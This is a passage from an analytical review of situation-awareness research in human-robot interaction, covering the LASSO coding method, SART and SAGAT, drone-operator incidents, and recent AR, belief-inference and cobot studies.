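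The difference in activities may also have come from the robots, which were different models. The one with the video interface had lights that the operator could switch on in dark areas, and a second camera facing backwards. The other had a single camera and no lights of this kind, and its map blocks sometimes covered the picture. Drury and colleagues credit the "well-lit, dual-camera video stream" for operators' better grasp of whether the robot was moving. A map-centred interface on a robot with lights and two cameras might have done just as well.

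The number of remarks also depends on how often operators have something to remark on. Noticing that the robot has stopped is coded as positive for activities, so operators whose robots stop more often can collect more positive codes. One operator using the video interface saw red warnings on nearly every side and said they were stuck. That remark shows good awareness, but fourteen such remarks against six could mean either that operators noticed more or that they got stuck more.

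Two researchers did the coding, and both coded the same two runs to check their agreement. Drury and colleagues report a kappa of .79, ".68 after chance has been excluded". Kappa excludes chance by definition, so .79 is most likely the plain proportion of codes on which the coders agreed, and .68 is kappa. That is well below the 0.926 from the RoboCup incidents, but it is arguably more informative, because these coders had to tell different kinds of awareness apart. They discussed their disagreements before coding the remaining runs, which may have made them more consistent, but Drury and colleagues don't report a second check.

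### What operators don't say

LASSO's biggest weakness is that it depends on operators speaking. The experiment produced an average of 12 remarks per run, about one every two minutes. An operator who is unaware of a problem and says nothing about it gets no negative code. For example, the operator at the 2002 competition who drove for several minutes with the camera pointing sideways probably would not have mentioned the camera, having lost track of where it was pointing. LASSO would have detected this only once the operator wondered aloud why the robot kept hitting things.

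Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, describe the same problem with ratings by expert observers. When someone's attention has narrowed, their actions and words may not show what they have missed.

One alternative is to ask operators to rate themselves. The most popular method of this kind is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which people usually fill in after the task. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) sets out how it works. Participants answer ten questions about the demands on their attention (D), the attention they had to give (S) and their understanding of the situation (U), and the score is:

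SART = U − (D − S)

If an operator's ratings add up to 12 for understanding, 10 for demand and 16 for supply, the score is 12 − (10 − 16) = 18. Another operator, who is more alert but understands less, has 8, 10 and 20, and also scores 18. So a designer can't tell from the total how well either operator understood the situation, let alone whether the trouble was with the robot's location or its battery.

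A more basic problem is that people don't know what they have missed. Keyes and colleagues had seen many participants report that the robot hadn't hit anything when it had damaged the arena, so they gave little weight to self-assessments. LASSO seems clearly better here, because the coders check what the operator says against what happened.

The other main alternative is to stop the task and question the operator. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation, blank the screen and ask the operator what is going on, then compare the answers with the actual state of the simulation. This method also measures the awareness of operators who don't talk while they work, because everyone has to answer the same questions.

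*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), which compares augmented-reality and mobile interfaces, is a recent example with a real robot. The experiment has three pauses, one of them linked to a remote-controlled car that suddenly comes out from behind a table. At each pause, participants answer three questions about their surroundings and three about the robot, including what it is about to do.

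Pausing also causes problems. Senaratne and colleagues point out that researchers can't interrupt a real mission at random, and that a question may draw the operator's attention to something they would otherwise have ignored. An operator who has just had to guess the battery level will probably keep an eye on it from then on. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Endsley found that the interruptions weren't intrusive, but the tests were in simulations. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of systematic reviews, found limited evidence of validity for most of the 38 tools it covered. SAGAT had the most extensive evidence, but there were some concerns about how practical it is to use.

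LASSO's categories don't require think-aloud, though. Researchers could write one SAGAT question for each category, such as "Which mode is the robot in?" or "What is directly behind it?" With eight operators and three pauses, they would have 24 answers about status for each interface, instead of the eight and ten remarks that operators happened to make about it in 2007. Think-aloud would still help show why an operator was confused, which a wrong answer doesn't reveal.

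By 2010, Keyes and colleagues were using the five categories mainly as goals for designing an interface. They still listened to what operators said, but measured awareness mostly by collisions and completion times. In one experiment, nineteen people drove the same robot with different versions of the interface. They averaged 5.4 collisions with only the front camera view and 3.6 with both front and rear views. The versions with a rear view also let operators reverse as if they were driving forwards, so the extra view may not be the only reason for the drop. Even so, this experiment is much better evidence about surroundings awareness than the comparison of two different robots.

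Completion time is harder to interpret. In another experiment, eighteen people steered a robot through a very narrow course using different displays of the distance to nearby obstacles. They averaged 508 seconds and 8.78 collisions with coloured boxes, and 495 seconds and 6.00 collisions with lines drawn around a model of the robot. People were nearly as fast with the boxes, even though the boxes apparently didn't keep them well informed. The boxes were red for most of the run, so people tended to ignore them.

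## How has it been extended, and what do researchers use now?

### From ground robots to drones

In 2006 Drury and colleagues adapted the 2003 definition to drones. They thought it had worked well for ground robots, but found "surroundings" and "status" too coarse for aircraft. For example, high winds or a thunderstorm can force a drone to land immediately, so they wanted to treat weather separately from other surroundings. To find out what else operators needed to know, they watched people fly drones, interviewed them, and flew four drones of their own.

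In the new version, the operator needs to understand:

- the drone's position in three dimensions, relative to points on the ground, terrain, other aircraft and any targets;
- where it will be in the near future, relative to the same things;
- the weather near it;
- its health (whether anything is malfunctioning) and its other settings, such as which camera is in use;
- its logic, meaning how its built-in programming will respond to events;
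- its mission, and how far it has got;
- how far to trust it to carry out commands correctly and send back accurate data.

The entry on prediction fills a gap in the 2003 definition, and the entry on logic also helps with prediction. An operator who knows that a drone is programmed to fly home when it loses contact can guess where it is heading if it then leaves its course.

A clause about trust replaces the 2003 clause about certainty. The version for teams requires "the trust m has" in each piece of information, where m is one of the humans. This isn't entirely an improvement, because an operator who wrongly trusts a faulty altitude reading meets that requirement if it is taken literally.

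Drury and colleagues made overall mission awareness part of human-drone awareness, as an understanding of the drones' missions and their progress, which leaves four parts instead of five. They don't explain why, but the change makes sense if each aircraft has its own assignment. It works less well when several drones share a job. For example, everyone might know that all three drones had finished their assigned searches but not notice that the assignments had left out a strip of ground.

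The robots' side of the definition changed much less. A drone still needs to know its commands and constraints. Drones working together also need to know about any exceptional weather or health problems affecting the others.

Operators need everything on the list, but other people need less. For air traffic controllers, Drury and colleagues marked five kinds of information as fully relevant: which drone is which, where it is, where it will be, the weather near it, and how far to trust all this. A drone's logic, mission and progress are only partly relevant to them. Pilots of nearby crewed aircraft fully need only the identities and the trust. Position and weather matter to them mainly when avoiding a collision or a storm would change a flight path. (It is hard to see how a pilot would know that a collision was possible without already knowing where the drone was, so presumably the controller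 has to keep watch.)

### Ten incidents with the Desert Hawk

Drury and colleagues tried out the new categories on notes from a ten-day course in which seven Air Force personnel learned to fly the Desert Hawk, a light foam drone with a four-foot wingspan. The drone usually flies itself between waypoints. None of the students had flown a drone before. On each flight, one student was the pilot and another watched the sensor images.

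The researchers listed the kinds of awareness that were missing or insufficient in each of ten incidents in which a pilot had trouble completing the mission. Most incidents involved more than one kind.

| Awareness that was lacking | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Current position relative to other things | 5 |
| Weather | 3 |
| The drone's logic | 3 |
| Mission progress | 3 |
| Predicted position | 2 |
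| The drone's health | 1 |
| Trust | 1 |
| Other people's activities | 1 |

One pilot chose a landing zone on top of a building after zooming in so far that the map was a blur of pixels. Another didn't realise the drone was stuck flying in circles. Three of the four crashes involved wind or other weather.

In the most dramatic incident, two pairs of students were flying two drones at night from two ground stations. Each station's interface showed only one drone. Neither pair knew what the other was doing, how close together the drones were, or when and where the other drone would land. So the students shouted questions across the room and ran between the stations to avoid a collision.

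This case used the human-human part of the definition, which the rescue competitions couldn't test. The students noticed that they lacked the information and got it another way, so a method that counted only crashes would have missed the incident.

The finer categories were useful for design. Under the 2003 scheme, all ten incidents would have counted as human-robot problems, a few with a second label. The 2006 version separates pilots who didn't know the wind speed from pilots who didn't know where the drone was, so Drury and colleagues could recommend adding wind speed to the display and showing spatial relationships better.

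This is a weak test of the definition, though. Drury and colleagues write that they added weather because of their observations of drone operators, which seem to include the same training course, so the category was likely to fit. They also don't report whether a second person would have assigned the same labels, and one label looks doubtful. Pilots often forgot that one of the cameras reversed the controls. The paper's example of "status" is knowing which camera is in use, for this reason, but the researchers classed the incident under current and predicted position.

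They are more careful about causes than in 2003, writing that more information would have helped to varying degrees but would not have prevented every problem. For example, it would not have freed the stuck control surface that caused one of the crashes.

They also suggested that it would be better to check at fixed intervals throughout a flight which kinds of awareness the pilot had and which were missing. This would largely address the hindsight problem in the competition studies, because it would also cover the uneventful parts of a flight.

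### What other researchers took from the work

The drone paper builds directly on the 2003 definition, but Drury co-wrote both. In other groups' work, the project's design advice and methods are easier to find than the definition's five parts.

Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007), in *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, started from four of Yanco and her colleagues' design recommendations, including providing a map and using fewer windows. They took their definitions of awareness from Endsley and from Dourish and Bellotti. They built an interface that combines the map, a model of the robot and the video in one three-dimensional scene, viewed from just above and behind the robot. They compared it with a conventional interface that showed these in separate parts of the screen.

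In a simulated maze, 32 people took an average of 212 seconds and had 30 collisions using the three-dimensional interface, compared with 249 seconds and 237 collisions using the conventional one. Another eight people drove a real robot that was more than 700 metres away. They took 270 seconds and had 6 collisions using the three-dimensional interface, compared with 553 seconds and 83 collisions using the conventional one.

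These are large effects, and much better evidence for the guidelines than the changes from one competition to the next. But the interface followed all four recommendations at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Nielsen and colleagues measured time, collisions and workload, but not what operators knew.

The previous year, Clarkson and Arkin's *Applying Heuristic Evaluation to Human-Robot Interaction Systems* had drawn on guidelines by Scholtz. In heuristic evaluation, a few people inspect an interface against a list of rules of thumb, which is an inexpensive way to find faults. Yanco and her colleagues had rejected the method because the standard rules didn't suit robots, so Clarkson and Arkin wrote new ones. They found that three to five evaluators using their list could spot 40–60% of the known problems in a rescue robot's interface. Their first rule is to give the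 operator "just enough" information to tell whether to intervene, without causing overload, an upper limit that the 2003 definition lacks.

LASSO has influenced how researchers measure awareness. Senaratne and colleagues cite Drury's 2007 work, evidently the LASSO paper, for how it used the think-aloud method, but they took their definition of awareness from Endsley.

### Too little awareness, and too much

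Senaratne and colleagues object to the assumption that an operator should ideally know everything all the time. They interviewed 16 people who worked repeatedly with robots, on tasks as different as searching disaster sites, picking apples, making aircraft parts and practising surgery. From the interviews they developed a framework that separates the awareness an operator *needs* at a given moment from the awareness the operator *has*. Both change during a mission, and the gap between them can take five forms:

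- With excess awareness, the operator is keeping track of more than the task requires. This may do no immediate harm, but it adds to mental load and can tire the operator or leave less attention for other work.
- With incomplete awareness, the operator knows only part of what is needed.
- With inaccurate awareness, the operator has misread the information, and may interfere when the robot is doing fine.
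- Awareness latency is the delay between the moment a robot needs help and the moment the operator realises it.
- With awareness loss, the operator never realises it.

Latency is the easiest of these to measure:

latency = time the operator recognises the need − time the need arises

If a robot gets stuck 100 seconds into a run and the operator notices at 140 seconds, the latency is 40 seconds. An analyst using the 2003 scheme would record one human-robot problem whether the operator took five seconds or five minutes to notice. In earlier work, Senaratne and colleagues also related latency to operators' eye movements, hoping to estimate awareness continuously without stopping the task.

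Someone still has to decide when the need arose. That is simple enough for a stuck robot, but much harder for one whose map slowly stops matching the building. Analysts have to make a similar decision when they apply Drury, Scholtz and Yanco's definition of an awareness violation.

The interviews do help with another question left open in 2003, how the awareness a team needs depends on the robot's autonomy. Seven of the people whom Senaratne and colleagues interviewed described needing more awareness when the robot was less autonomous. Two of the seven had also used a system in which either the human or the robot could change the level of autonomy, and with that system they sometimes needed more awareness when the robot was more autonomous. They had to notice when the robot had changed the level and judge whether the change was right. If they disagreed with it, they could end up struggling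 with the robot for control. So the relation seems to depend partly on who decides how autonomous the robot is.

More robots also meant more to keep track of, and some participants said they then needed a more abstract picture of the mission because nobody could follow each robot in detail. This is a sensible response, since the 2003 definition requires more of an operator with each added robot.

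All 16 participants agreed that the awareness they needed varied over time, but the interviewers had asked *how* it fluctuated, which presumes that it does. Fourteen of the 16 also worked in robotics research or engineering, and none called themselves a novice. The framework seems plausible, but the interviews can't establish how much awareness is too much. An operator who ignores a reliable robot's battery for an hour saves some effort, but the robot might run out of power in a tunnel.

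One practical use of the idea is to tell operators when they need to pay more attention. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) describes a search and rescue system that does this by turning sensor readings into a score, based on factors such as risks to the robot and signs of human activity.

### Endsley's levels in a recent experiment

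Recent studies mostly start from Endsley's three levels of perception, comprehension and projection. One example is *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, from September 2026. It doesn't cite the 2003 definition, although it examines a very similar question about what people know about a robot they are working with and whether the interface helps.

Thirty people took part, half with augmented-reality glasses and half with a phone. They worked in a cluttered room with a four-legged robot, which went ahead to find tables where the participants had to solve word puzzles. Both interfaces gave the same information. The phone showed it on a map, while the glasses also drew the robot's position and route over the real room. A researcher drove the robot along a fixed path so that everyone met the same events, which included the remote-controlled car, an overhead obstacle and a person who walked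 in looking at a phone.

The glasses improved people's perception of the robot (p = .028), but not their comprehension of what it was doing or their ability to predict what it would do next. They made no significant difference to awareness of the surroundings at any level. The benefit for perception came mainly from one question at the first pause, when 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones (p = .02). The researchers tested three such questions separately, and a standard correction for three tests would lower the significance threshold to about .017, which this result narrowly misses.

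Eye tracking suggests why the glasses didn't help people notice their surroundings. People with phones spent 65% of their viewing time on the screen. People with glasses spent 35% on the small map in the corner and another 28% on the graphics drawn over the room. Both groups spent about 30% looking at the room itself.

Endsley's levels are useful because they separate knowing where the robot is from predicting where it will go. The 2003 categories would have grouped the two or left prediction out. But Endsley's levels don't distinguish the robot from its surroundings, and the researchers needed to ask about each separately, so they used a grid of two subjects and three levels.

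Their "surroundings" also differ from those in the 2003 definition, where the word means whatever is near the *robot*. In this experiment, the car and the overhead obstacle were hazards to the *person*. An operator in another building doesn't need to watch out for such hazards, and none of the definition's five parts covers them.

### What robots know about people

The 2003 definition required a robot to know only a person's commands and constraints, but current requirements go further. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) started with a NASA standard and collected 361 requirements from standards, technical reports and research papers. They sorted these into six broad categories, including "information sharing and awareness". Commands come under "control and coordination" instead, so much of what the 2003 definition calls robot-human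 awareness wouldn't count as awareness in their scheme. Another category covers monitoring the team's performance, for example with a system that detects an operator's fatigue and adjusts its operations.

A more ambitious idea is for a robot to estimate what a person believes. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, built a system that keeps two maps of the objects in a house. The first is the robot's own, and the second is its estimate of where the person thinks everything is. When the person is in the camera's view, the system works out which way they are facing and which objects they can see, then updates those objects on the second map. If the person is out of view for a while, it estimates the route they took and what they would have seen on the way.

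The main test was a simulation called "Parents are Out!" Someone leaves a tidy house, most of the objects move while they are away, and they come back and walk through the rooms with the robot following. Kolb and colleagues compared the robot's estimate with the simulated person's actual beliefs:

error = (1/N) × Σ (shortest total distance between matched objects of each type)

N is the number of objects, and objects of the same type are interchangeable. Suppose the robot estimates that the person believes two spoons are at 0 and 3 metres along a counter, but the person actually believes they are at 1 and 3 metres. In the best match, one spoon's position is wrong by a metre and the other's is correct, so the average error is half a metre. In the simulation, the average error was about 0.36 metres per object.

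This goes well beyond the robot-human part of the 2003 definition, which Kolb and colleagues do not cite. They based their work on Endsley's first level and research on mental models. A robot of this kind could detect a gap in someone's awareness and fill it. In a demonstration, the system picked out misplaced objects that mattered for a task such as cooking. With the most precise prompts, 77% of the objects it chose were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant ones.

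The main limitation is that the simulated person noticed everything in view and updated their beliefs by the same method as the robot. Real people fit these assumptions much less well, as the augmented-reality experiment showed. Kolb and colleagues ran the system on a real robot but measured its accuracy only in simulation. They point out that nobody has yet collected suitable data on what people notice around a house or workplace.

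### Robots that keep track of each other

Moraes, Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *Situation Aware Locomotion for Dual Mobile Cobots in Shared Environments*, applied Endsley's levels to the robots themselves. They simulated two wheeled robots with arms, sharing a space four metres square. The system tracks each robot's position and speed, whether it is carrying something, the posture of its arm, and whether either robot is in a shared zone such as an intersection. It uses this information to decide which robot should go first. It also projects both robots' movements a short time ahead to predict whether they will come too close. For example, if the robots are 1.2 metres apart and driving straight at each other, each at 0.3 metres per second, they will be 0.6 metres apart after one second. If the minimum allowed distance is 0.7 metres, one of them has to give way.

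The method succeeded in all 300 of its trials. Robots that ignored each other succeeded in a third of theirs, and so did robots with a fixed rule that robot 1 always goes first. But there were only three scenarios, and the 100 trials of each method in each scenario differed only by small changes in the starting positions. At the intersection, the fixed rule worked as well as the new method. When an obstacle blocked the path, both simpler methods failed every time because Moraes and colleagues hadn't given them any way to choose another route. The experiment shows that the extra information can be useful, but it provides little evidence of how well the method would work in a busy factory.

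Moraes and colleagues don't cite the 2003 definition either, and their system covers a different part of the problem. The robot-robot part of that definition includes other robots' commands and plans, but not their positions, their loads or where they will be a second later. It also requires robots to know enough to reassign tasks among themselves. The two robots in their simulation can give way to each other, but if one broke down, the other couldn't take over its job.
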